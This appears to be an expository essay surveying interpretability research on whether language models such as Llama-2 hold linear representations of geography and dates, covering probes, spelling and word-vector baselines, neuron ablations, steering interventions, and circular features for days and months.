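When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions for missing countries, most were in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map but in the wrong place. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates for places, and that the probe memorises how to convert these into degrees. But they acknowledged that yes-or-no features for areas larger or smaller than countries could explain the result.

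Suppose the example also includes Sweden, with an average latitude of 60, and an entry for "Nordic" that is 1 for both Sweden and Norway. With Norway missing from the training data, the probe's constant is about 9, so it must add 51 degrees for Swedish places. In training, the "Sweden" and "Nordic" entries are always 1 for the same places. Ridge regression splits the 51 evenly between them, because two weights of about 25.5 incur a smaller penalty than one of 51. Norwegian places have only the "Nordic" entry, so the probe puts them at 9 + 25.5, or about 35 degrees north. This is north of the constant but still much too far south, much like the errors that Gurnee and Tegmark saw, even though the model in the example has no latitude direction.

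### Cities, lakes and railway stations

The model might have one latitude direction for cities and another for lakes, which the probe adds together. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark also left out whole types of entity. For Llama-2-70b, the error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and from 0.173 to 0.203 for US places, and it stayed at 0.149 for historical figures. They didn't leave out any type that made up most of a dataset, such as towns and cities in the world data.

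The artworks were the exception, as their error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The rank correlation stayed high, so the probe still put the works in roughly the right order, but it shifted all their dates. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest this is because songs, films and books have different typical dates in the data.

These results make it less likely that each type of place has its own direction. They don't affect the country objection, because a feature for "in Norway" would apply to a fjord as well as to a city.

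### What the letters of a name give away

Someone who had never heard of Dallas County could still place "Iowa's Dallas County" on a map, because the name includes the state. In an October 2026 preprint, Garg measured how much of the probes' accuracy could come from such clues.

Garg's method compares each probe score with two reference points. The floor is the R² that one can reach from a simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the R² that one can reach from everything in the input. The gap between them is called the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

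U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the places and dates, the simple description is a count of every run of two to four characters in the name. For example, "Oslo" contributes "Os", "sl", "lo", "Osl", "slo" and "Oslo". Garg trained ridge regression, a small neural network and gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees) to predict coordinates or dates from these counts, and used whichever did best on validation data. These methods use no language model, so they can learn only from the training names and their labels, such as where names containing "Iowa" tend to be.

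Nobody knows the true ceiling for place names, so Garg set it to 1. For Llama-2-70b on world places, this gives U = (0.911 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61) = 0.77.

| Dataset | Floor (R² from letters alone) | Share of headroom, 7B | Share of headroom, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
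| Artworks | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling alone therefore accounts for more than half of the original R² for world and US places, but the probes recover most of what is left. The model evidently adds a lot that couldn't be learned from the training labels and spelling alone.

For New York, the models may do no better than the floor, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The largest model scored 0.36, within that range, and the smallest scored 0.22, below it. Garg attributes the high floor to borough names and numbers in the names of places. Gurnee and Tegmark took the improvement with model size as a sign that larger models might eventually map whole cities, but larger models may just be better at using these clues. Since the probes also did badly on boroughs left out of their training data, there is little reason to think that Llama-2 has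 a map of New York.

The artworks have the lowest floor, perhaps because the training and test data share no artists or authors, so learning the spelling of "Stephen King" can't help with the test items. This floor is also the least certain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.28, but even if it were 0.28, the smallest model would recover 71% of the headroom.

Garg treats U as approximate because it could be too low or too high. Setting the ceiling to 1 makes U too low if no method could predict the target perfectly. A better method of predicting the target from the letters would raise the floor and lower U. The comparison also slightly favours the letters, because Garg could choose a non-linear method for them, whereas the published probes are linear.

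Other studies have the same problem. Godey and colleagues split the same world places at random between training and test sets, so their scores also include any location information in the spelling of the names. In one experiment, Feuerstein and colleagues included the country in the input, as in "Manhattan, United States".

### The same test on other probes

Garg also computed floors for three other well-known sets of probes, using accuracy instead of R²:

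- **Othello:** the description records who last played on each square, but ignores the flipping of discs. This alone gives an accuracy of 0.80 for black, white and empty squares, while Garg's linear probe reached only 0.74. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the floor is 0.81 and the linear probe reached 0.99, which is 92% of the headroom. The network must therefore keep track of flips.
- **Truth:** the wording of number comparisons gives away whether they are true, with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so high scores within those datasets mean little. But a wording-based classifier trained on number comparisons was at chance (0.49) on Spanish translations, where Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97.
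- **Users:** *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) reports probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. The wording of the conversations gives 0.92 to 0.98.

Llama-2-Chat may still have a model of its user despite the last result. Language models wrote the conversations by playing users with the given attributes, so the clues were there by design. Some of these clues may reflect the style of the model that wrote them instead of the attribute. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

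### Maps from newspapers and novels

Word associations might explain why a probe can read Oslo's location from a model, though spelling can't. Texts about Oslo mention Norway, fjords and kroner, and researchers had used such associations to draw maps long before Llama-2.

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, applied latent semantic analysis to between 3 and 5 million words from each of three newspapers and computed the cosine between every pair of 50 large American cities. They then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plane so that the distances between them match a table of similarities as closely as possible. The resulting maps correlated with the real map at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

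These correlations are weak, but the method uses no coordinates until the map is finished, so the country objection doesn't apply to it. Its drawback is that the map has no fixed orientation. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the text used in *Language Encodes Geographical Information* could not be used to tell the real map from one with north and south reversed. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) applies the same approach to an imaginary place and reports that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle Earth.

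Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared word2vec with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people, and measured how much these probes reduced the average error compared with a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. The reduction was 50% for word2vec, 56% for the larger BERT and 36% for GPT-2. With a non-linear probe, word2vec had the largest reduction, at 67%. The language models' average errors were still thousands of kilometres. Word2vec had the advantage of training on dozens of times as much text as BERT.

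They also tested whether cities in the same country are neighbours. In word2vec, the average cosine was 0.51 between cities in the same country and 0.24 between cities in different countries. In GPT-2, the averages were 0.90 and 0.89. GPT-2's activations share a large common component, so its raw cosines probably understate how well it separates countries.

### Static vectors for the same places

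Barenholtz updated the comparison by testing static embeddings on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures, with the same split and the same kind of probe. Each name's vector was the average of the vectors for its words, so "Caspian Sea" was halfway between "Caspian" and "sea". For places, the R² was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with word2vec and 0.59 with fastText. For year of death, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.57. In the original study, the probes on Llama-2-7b scored 0.88 for places and 0.79 for year of death.

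To see what the probes might be detecting, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to a place name rises or falls with longitude or latitude. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Names of southern places were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". None of these words names a location, but the correlations reached 0.45.

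Part of Llama-2's advantage over static vectors must come from the model's layers, because neither having more numbers per name nor combining all the tokens of a name fully explains it. The advantage remains after reducing the activations to 300 components, and averaging Llama-2's input vectors over the whole name gave an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude.

### The right country, or the right place?

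Barenholtz's main argument is about what the extra accuracy consists of. In this dataset, about 96% of the variation in latitude and 97% of the variation in longitude is between countries. If we knew each place's true country and always predicted the average location of that country's training places, we would get an R² of 0.96, higher than any of the Llama-2 models achieved. The four-country example is therefore fairly close to the real data.

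To measure how well the predictions match the true values within countries, one can subtract each country's average from both and compute the correlation. A perfect map would score 1, and predictions based only on the country would score 0. The same method works with centuries in place of countries.

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | R², year of death | Correlation within centuries |
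|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| True country or century | 0.96 / 0.97 | – | 1.00 | – |

Llama-2 does better than GloVe within countries, but most of its gain in R² comes from putting places in the right country. Barenholtz also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, which removes any ordering within countries. This raised Llama-2's R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93.

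Next, Barenholtz removed country membership from the activations by predicting each activation from the place's country with a linear formula and subtracting the prediction. For Llama-2, a new probe trained on the remainder had an R² of 0.01 for latitude, down from 0.88. Almost any model would show a similar drop, because only 4% of the variation in latitude is within countries. Even a model with a perfect latitude direction would fall to about 0.04.

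The correlation within countries is much more informative here. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Ordering places correctly within countries would barely have improved the original probe's fit, so that probe made little use of information that the new one could use. If Llama-2 represented only which country a place is in, these correlations would be about zero. GloVe shares some of this finer information, but probably not most of it, because the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39 when Barenholtz also removed everything predictable from GloVe.

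This seems to me the wrong result to summarise, as Barenholtz does, by saying that every representation orders places poorly within countries.

This correlation is better evidence of a finer map than any of the original scores. But it could also come from smaller yes-or-no features, such as one for each American state, because many of the names still contain a state or province. A model that only recognised "Iowa's" and "Florida's" would put many American places in roughly the right order. Removing states and provinces as well as countries would show how much of the correlation depends on them.

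For historical figures, the correlation within centuries rose only from 0.12 to 0.13. Llama-2-7b can usually distinguish the fifteenth century from the seventeenth, but there is little sign that it can distinguish 1420 from 1480.

### One vector for each Wikipedia article

Averaging word vectors gives the same vector to every place or person named "Washington", so Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec. This method learns a static vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. The table covers only the places and people that have such a vector.

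| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

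The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and come close to Llama-2's on dates, but their median error on places is about twice Pythia's. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so Pythia probably places most names fairly well and gets some badly wrong. The evidence that static vectors close most of the gap is therefore much stronger for dates than for places.

Barenholtz acknowledges that the article vectors also have two advantages. They start from the correct article, whereas a language model has to infer what a name refers to, and they come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. They are meant to show that fixed associations can hold this much information, not to provide a fair comparison with Llama-2.

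One could reasonably reply that a static vector from which we can read a location is a crude map too, so finding one in word2vec doesn't make the one in Llama-2 any less real. But accepting this means giving up the contrast Gurnee and Tegmark began with, between a large collection of statistics and a model of the world. Barenholtz claims only that accurate probes can't settle whether language models have models of the world.

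### Leaving out a continent

If features for regions explain why probes can partly locate a missing country, the probes should fail when the whole region is missing. Barenholtz tested this by leaving out one continent at a time. The table gives the median errors in degrees.

| Left out | GloVe, latitude / longitude | Llama-2-7b, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 25 / 33 | 20 / 17 |
| Americas | 19 / 142 | 27 / 153 |
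| Asia | 12 / 77 | 7 / 70 |
| Europe | 38 / 39 | 34 / 24 |
| Oceania | 61 / 168 | 54 / 148 |
| None (random split) | 12 / 34 | 3 / 8 |

Across all five continents, Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. The article vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68, and every other set of vectors scored lower than Llama-2 on both.

A negative R² is weaker evidence against the probe here than usual, because R² uses the overall average as its baseline, and that average can't be calculated from training data that leaves out the Americas. Always predicting the average of the other continents would also give a negative R². For the Americas, that prediction would be off by roughly 145 degrees of longitude, estimated from the number of places on each continent. Llama-2's probe was off by 153 degrees, so it seems to have learned nothing useful about the longitude of the Americas from the rest of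 the world.

We would expect this if the probe relied on features for countries and regions. It is harder to reconcile with one straight direction for longitude that works everywhere, but the model could still have one. A probe learns whatever works best on the continents it was trained on, and some of that may be misleading elsewhere.

The language models did better than the other vectors on periods left out of the probe's training data. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five blocks of equal size by year of death and left out each in turn. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for GloVe, word2vec and the article vectors. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years with Llama-2 and 183 with GloVe. Guessing the average of the other four blocks would have been wrong by about 250 years or more. So a probe on Llama-2 can place people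 from a period it was not trained on between earlier and later ones. A separate feature for each century would not allow this, but overlapping features might, since a word like "musket" suits several centuries.

### Where the two baselines agree

Garg and Barenholtz used different baselines on the same data and reached similar figures. Letters give an R² of 0.61 for world places and 0.60 for year of death, and static word vectors give up to 0.59 and 0.57. Both find that Llama-2 does clearly better.

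Garg and Barenholtz interpret the remaining gain differently. Garg counts it as evidence that the model adds something beyond the text, and concludes that the claim about world places holds up. Barenholtz finds that the added information is mostly about which country a place is in. The two conclusions are compatible, because Garg's measure doesn't distinguish between a map and a list of countries. Knowing only each place's country would give an R² of 0.96, which recovers (0.96 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 90% of the headroom. That is more than Llama-2-70b recovers.

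Barenholtz covers only two of the six datasets, so there is no comparable static baseline for the artworks, where Garg's results favour the model most. The largest model Barenholtz tested is Llama-2-7b, and Garg relied on the published scores for the 7B and 70B models. So neither preprint shows whether a larger or more recent model would do better on a missing continent. They also don't test whether the model uses this information when it writes.

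Barenholtz recommends testing places whose location conflicts with their name and associations, but neither preprint does this. Moscow, Idaho, would be a good test case. Its name suggests Russia, so a probe should place it in the north-western United States only if the model's activations reflect which Moscow the text is about.

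## Does the model use these directions, and do they amount to a world model?

A probe can read latitude from a model's activations even if latitude never affects what the model writes. Suppose each activation has two entries. The first is 1 for places with a tropical climate and 0 for other places, and the second is the latitude. The later layers use only the first entry, and the model is more likely to mention palm trees when that entry is 1. A probe with the weights (0, 1) reads every latitude correctly, but changing the latitude entry doesn't change the output.

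Unused information of this kind may be common, since information that one layer has finished using stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. More generally, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) point out in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* that as long as different texts have different activations, anything that can be worked out from the text can, in principle, also be worked out from the activation. A probe therefore measures how easy the property is to extract.

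A researcher might also conclude that a model uses latitude when it uses only climate. Suppose the model represents climate but not latitude. A probe could still predict latitude roughly from the climate representation, because tropical places are near the equator. Changing activations along the probe's direction would then change how often the model mentions palm trees, which could look like evidence that it uses latitude.

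A convincing intervention should change the output more than a random vector of the same length would, in a way that fits the feature, and across different kinds of question. Latitude affects the length of a day in June and the vegetation, so if a model uses a latitude direction, moving a city along it should change the answers about both.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) sets out similar requirements from philosophy. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. For example, a paper map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A driver who navigates by the map uses only the information about streets, so for that driver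 the map represents the streets and not the ink. Yetman argues that the four conditions are together sufficient, but doesn't claim that each is necessary. A linear probe is evidence for the first two conditions at most.

### Neurons that match the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence of use in the feed-forward blocks. Each number that passes through the non-linear function in such a block is called a neuron. Slightly simplified, a neuron adds this to the residual stream:

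f(r·x) w

Here x is the activation, r is the vector the neuron reads with, w is the vector it writes, and f is the non-linear function. A neuron is therefore a small probe that the model learned in training.

Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input weights r or output weights w had a high cosine similarity with a direction their probes had learned. The dot products of those neurons' weight vectors with the activations for places, people and artworks tracked location or date for every type of entity. For neuron 3,610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b, the correlation with the true dates was 0.77.

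They regard these neurons as very strong evidence that the model uses space and time. The correlations alone can't show this, since a vector chosen for its similarity to a date probe is bound to give similar readings. The existence of such neurons is more telling, because the model's training never involved a table of coordinates or dates. A neuron that reads the probe's direction and writes something in response is also using that direction, though finding out what for requires interfering with the neuron.

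In one of two tests, Gurnee and Tegmark fixed L19.3610 at a series of values while Llama-2-7b predicted the decade of a famous song, a film and a book. Changing this neuron alone changed the model's top prediction for all three. For comparison, they also fixed the nine neurons numbered 0 to 8 in the same layer, though neurons with equally long output vectors would have made a stricter comparison. Three titles is also a small sample, but the result still shows that a single neuron can push a predicted date up or down.

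### What the model gets wrong without them

Their other test was closer to ordinary use. They ran Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia articles about places and modern entertainment, fixed one neuron at zero, and recorded where its next-token predictions worsened most. They measured this by the increase in loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. An increase of 2 means this probability has fallen to about a seventh of its original value.

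Gurnee and Tegmark list the ten worst cases for each of two space neurons and two time neurons. The descriptions below come from reading those lists.

| Neuron | Type | The ten worst cases | Largest increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L20.7573 | Space | All describe climates | 2.11 |
| L20.7423 | Space | All seem to concern Europe, and in five the missing word is "Europe" | 1.97 |
| L18.9387 | Time | Nine concern pop music, and seven mention a date from 1991 to 1993 | 2.25 |
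| L19.3610 | Time | Songs, films and shows from many periods, with a digit of a year missing in two | 1.08 |

The climate neuron looks a lot like the invented example. In seven of its ten cases, the missing token is Aw or Am, which are codes for tropical climates in the Köppen classification system. In six of the seven, the preceding text contains the word "tropical", so the model could work out the code without knowing where the place is. This neuron may track how tropical a text is, which would make it correlate strongly with latitude in any list of places.

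The table doesn't rule out latitude. Wikipedia articles about places often have a section on climate, where knowing the latitude would help. Places whose climate is unusual for their latitude could separate the two explanations. Quito is almost on the equator, but its altitude keeps the weather mild all year. A latitude neuron should respond to Quito much as it does to Singapore, while a neuron for tropical climates should respond to the two cities differently.

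The Europe neuron is hard to explain if the model places locations on a scale of degrees, but it is what we would expect if the model had yes-or-no features for regions. Similarly, L18.9387 looks more like a feature for the early 1990s than a timeline. In their first preprint, Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that models use a mesh of reference points at several scales and represent each place or date as a combination of the nearest ones. "Europe" and "the early 1990s" would be natural points in such a mesh. If the conjecture is right, a model could represent positions fairly precisely without having any neuron for latitude.

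L19.3610 can change the predicted decade, but there is little sign that the model depends on it for dates. Only two of the ten cases where disabling it did the most damage involve predicting a year, and the damage is smaller than for the other three neurons. Other neurons may carry the same information, and later layers sometimes compensate when researchers disable part of a network, so a small effect doesn't prove that the part was unused.

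### Moving cities

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tried to supply the causal evidence that they thought Gurnee and Tegmark lacked. They used two older and smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They trained probes to predict cities' coordinates, then repeatedly adjusted each city's activation in the middle of the model to move the probe's prediction towards or away from the city's true location.

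In one experiment, the researchers trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the last layer's activations. Moving the earlier activations towards the city's true location made this classifier more accurate, moving them away made it less accurate, and random noise made no difference. When they moved Tokyo's activations towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the classifier's answer. This shows that a change in the middle of GPT-Neo affects the last layer in the expected direction. But the researchers added the classifier themselves, so the experiment does not show what GPT-Neo itself would write.

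Researchers gave GPT-Neo sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of" and checked which word it predicted next. The results were very lopsided.

| Change after 80 adjustments | Towards the true location | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | +0.0018 | −0.50 |
| Share with the correct answer in the top five | +0.0035 | −0.70 |
| Average score of the correct answer | +0.01 | −9.25 |

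Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-Neo was already performing close to its best, so better coordinates could hardly help, while removing the spatial information did severe damage. But moving the coordinates away from the truth lowered accuracy to nearly zero, which means that accuracy started at only about 50%. If GPT-Neo used its coordinates to choose the country, correcting them should have fixed many of the wrong answers, but it fixed almost none.

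The size of the adjustments may explain the imbalance. For a linear probe with weights w and a squared error, each adjustment multiplies the probe's error by a constant:

towards the truth: 1 − 2η‖w‖²

away from the truth: 1 + 2η‖w‖²

where η sets the size of the steps. Suppose these numbers are 0.9 and 1.1. After 80 steps, an error of 5 degrees has either shrunk to about a thousandth of a degree or grown to roughly 10,000 degrees, which is not a place. An activation pushed that far would probably wreck the prediction whatever the direction meant. A random push of the same length would have tested this, but Chen and colleagues report a comparison with random noise only for the classifier. The small improvement is statistically reliable, as it recurred over 100 repetitions, but it is weak support for the claim that the model relies on a map.

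### Changing when Karl Popper was born

Heinzerling and Inui's experiments on Llama-2 are much stronger. They asked the model for one number about each of 1,000 well-known people or places, such as a year of birth, a population or a longitude. They then used partial least squares regression to find the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the model's own answers, right or wrong. Using seven directions, the regression predicted Llama-2-13b's answers for year of birth with an R² of 0.91.

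Next, they added multiples of one direction at a time to the activations for 100 new people or places, and asked the question again. They kept the multiples within the range they had measured for real activations, which avoids unrealistically large pushes. The table shows the results for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902. The last column is the rank correlation between the size of the push and the year in the answer.

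| Direction | Strongest push down | No push | Strongest push up | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1815 | 1902 | 1941 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1955 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 1880 | 1902 | 2012 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1906 | 1902 | 1929 | 0.39 |

The average correlation for year of birth was 0.84 over all 100 people. It was 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude, so the evidence that the model uses these directions is stronger for time than for space.

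The answers mostly moved in the right order, but not always by sensible amounts. Llama-2-13b's original answer for the population of Zittau, a town in Germany, was 40,000. The smallest upward push raised this to 10 million, and the largest raised it to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui therefore call the representations monotonic, meaning that a larger push along the direction gives a larger answer, and say that the population direction is clearly not linear. They suspect that the answers tend towards numbers that occur often in the training text.

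Heinzerling and Inui also checked whether a push along the direction for one property changed the answers about others, and it changed them a lot. The average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the rest in Llama-2-7b, and 0.85 and 0.58 in Llama-2-13b. Some of this is reasonable, since someone born later will usually die later, but it is hard to see why a later year of birth should alter a longitude. They suggest that the smaller model has a shared direction for "larger number", which the rest of the model converts into years, metres or people depending on the question. Part of what looks like a direction for time may therefore be a direction for size, though the larger model seems to have more specific directions as well.

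In all these tests, the researchers asked the model for the same number they were changing. Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether the model uses the same positions to decide who was born earlier, Einstein or Popper. They also leave open whether the model would still write that Popper left Vienna in the 1930s if its representation of his birth year were moved to 1968.

### Above, below and behind

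In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied layouts described in the prompt, such as "The cup is above the table", rather than places and dates that a model remembers from training. They found a three-dimensional space within the activations of Llama 3.2 (2024) in which "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and "above and right" was close to the sum of "above" and "right". They then asked where the object was, and added one of these directions to the activation just before the model answered.

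The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of 600 trials. Steering worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only in 79% of trials for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but that doesn't explain why steering usually failed for "behind", which is a single word. "In front" and "behind" were also far from opposite before they reduced the activations to three dimensions, so the front-behind axis may largely be a product of the reduction.

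The answers were scored by looking for the steered word, so the successes could also have a simpler explanation. A vector that made the word "above" more likely would pass this test even if it had nothing to do with space. To show that the model's representation of the scene had changed, one would have to steer the model towards placing the cup above the table and then ask what was underneath the cup.

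### From "literal world models" to "basic ingredients"

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded in the abstract of their first preprint that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". They went further in the discussion, writing that predicting the next token is enough to learn a literal map of the world, given a large enough model and enough data.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, replied soon afterwards. He had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion. He argued that some numbers in the model can correlate with location without representing it, and that nobody with a real map would put dozens of American cities in the Atlantic, as the probe did. He also cited the older maps made from word statistics as evidence that location can be recovered from text without a large language model, because cities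 such as Dallas and Austin turn up in sentences about Texas.

Gurnee and Tegmark are more cautious in the published version of the paper. They write that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", and they "conjecture, but do not show" that these support a fuller model which the network uses for inference and prediction. This wording concedes much of the objection, but calling coordinates an ingredient still implies that some larger calculation uses them, and the evidence is weakest for that claim.

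Researchers disagree partly about what "world model" means. Tehenan and colleagues define a spatial world model as a set of objects with positions in three-dimensional space, and explicitly leave out movement, so any accurate list of coordinates would qualify. Chen and colleagues cite a definition from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, on which a world model lets an agent predict the consequences of its actions, which fixed coordinates alone could not do. Marcus wants a model that supports reliable answers to new questions, a requirement that researchers can test.

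The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus consulted, proposed such a test. A researcher would ask the language model for the distance between a city that the probe places in the Atlantic and a city that the probe places correctly. If the answer doesn't reflect the wrong position, the model isn't using the map. Davis was willing to bet at very long odds that the answer wouldn't reflect it.

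Davis would probably win the bet, but we would learn little about the model from that, because the error may come from the probe. Ridge regression pulls the probe's predictions towards the average. If it pulled every longitude a fifth of the way towards zero, Boston would move from 71 degrees west to 57 degrees west, which is in the ocean, even if the model had Boston in the right place. A better test would move Boston's activation by a known amount and check whether the model's answers about distances, neighbouring cities and time zones changed to match.

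Gurnee and Tegmark report an obstacle to doing this with Llama-2: in preliminary experiments, the models had trouble with basic questions about spatial and temporal relations unless they reasoned in several steps. For those models, this gives some support to Marcus's view, since a person with a usable map can see at a glance which of two cities is further north.

Correct answers wouldn't show that a model has a world model either. Yetman imagines a woman called Maha who has to collect her children on her way home from work by a route she has never driven. If she arrives with the children, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or turned right at every corner and happened to reach them that way. A model could likewise answer that Oslo is north of Rome because its training text included that statement. Showing that it uses a map requires both correct answers to a wide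 range of questions and an intervention that changes those answers in the way that a change to the map should.

However, the cities misplaced in the Atlantic are a weaker objection than they seem, because a map can be inaccurate and still count as a map. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto on which only the highways were correct would still be useful to a driver who kept to them.

### Does it matter that the map came from text?

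Marcus treats the success of older methods as a reason to think that Llama-2's representation of geography reflects only correlations. Heinzerling and Inui agree that whatever language models represent about years or coordinates must come from patterns in their training text, because the models have no senses with which to measure anything. In their view, the most one can hope for is that the structure inside the model matches the structure of the world.

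But people also make maps from text. A geographer who had never left home could draw a fair map of a foreign country from travellers' letters, and we would judge it by whether the towns were in the right places and whether anyone could find their way with it. We wouldn't refuse to call it a map because the information came from letters. None of Yetman's four conditions concerns the source of the information either.

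Whether a model uses the information is also a better way to distinguish Llama-2 from the older methods. Louwerse and Zwaan drew a rough map from their newspaper cosines, but nothing had used that map before they drew it. When Heinzerling and Inui shifted the model's representation of Popper along a direction, its later layers turned the change into a different year. The older studies therefore undermine the argument from probes, because they show that simple methods also produce readable geography, but they don't undermine the argument from interventions.

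A model that learned its map of the world from what people write should be much more likely to represent "Europe" or "tropical" than degrees of latitude, and the ablations are consistent with this. Its errors should also reflect the text, so two cities that writers often mention together may be closer on the model's map than they are in reality.

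## Which concepts are not single straight directions?

A straight direction suits a property that runs from less to more, such as latitude, but not the days of the week, which repeat in a cycle. Several language models arrange the days in a circle, and researchers have also found curves and helices for months, years and numbers. These shapes count against the linear representation hypothesis only under some definitions of "linear".

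### Three things "linear" can mean

People often confuse three claims about a feature, each of which can be true without the others. The first is that the feature lies along one direction, so that its values are points on a line. The second is that it lies in a small flat subspace, such as a plane. The third is that a linear formula can recover its value, whatever shape the values form.

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle, using two entries of its activations.

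| Day | Number | First entry (cosine) | Second entry (sine) | Best linear guess at the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.0 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.8 |
| Wednesday | 3 | −0.22 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Thursday | 4 | −0.90 | 0.43 | 4.0 |
| Friday | 5 | −0.90 | −0.43 | 5.8 |
| Saturday | 6 | −0.22 | −0.97 | 6.2 |
| Sunday | 7 | 0.62 | −0.78 | 5.0 |

No direction in this plane puts the days in order. The second entry, for example, ranks them Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday. The best linear formula for the day's number has an R² of only 0.66 and puts Monday between Wednesday and Thursday.

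Each entry is still a linear reading, and the two together identify the day exactly. A linear probe can also detect Wednesday, because the dot product of Wednesday's vector with itself is 1, while its dot product with any other day's vector is at most 0.62. As with the Othello discs, a probe can fail simply because the researcher trained it to predict the wrong label.

A probe can read a concept that isn't a single straight direction. For example, it can read years that lie on a curve, or the rough latitudes of 200 countries that have separate directions and don't fit in a small subspace.

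### Circles for days and months

Finding a feature in a plane isn't enough to show that it needs two dimensions, since the plane might contain two unrelated features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels and colleagues, therefore gives a test. A feature f is reducible if some rotation R and shift c split it into two parts,

Rf + c = (a, b)

that meet either of two conditions. One is that a and b are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. The other is that the data are a mixture: b is always zero for some of the inputs, and these don't overlap with the rest. Breeds of dog would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction. A feature that no rotation and shift can split in either way is irreducible.

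The two entries in the table above are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. But a strict reading of the mixture condition would still disqualify seven exact points, since a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the data. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to meeting each condition.

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders. To rebuild a circle from only two vectors, an autoencoder would usually need both at once, which its sparsity penalty discourages. It should therefore learn many vectors spread around the circle, with high cosines between neighbours. The researchers grouped the autoencoder's vectors by cosine, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes. In GPT-2, they found circular arrangements for days, months and years of the twentieth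 century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on their combined score. In Mistral 7B, they found circular arrangements for days and months. They found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

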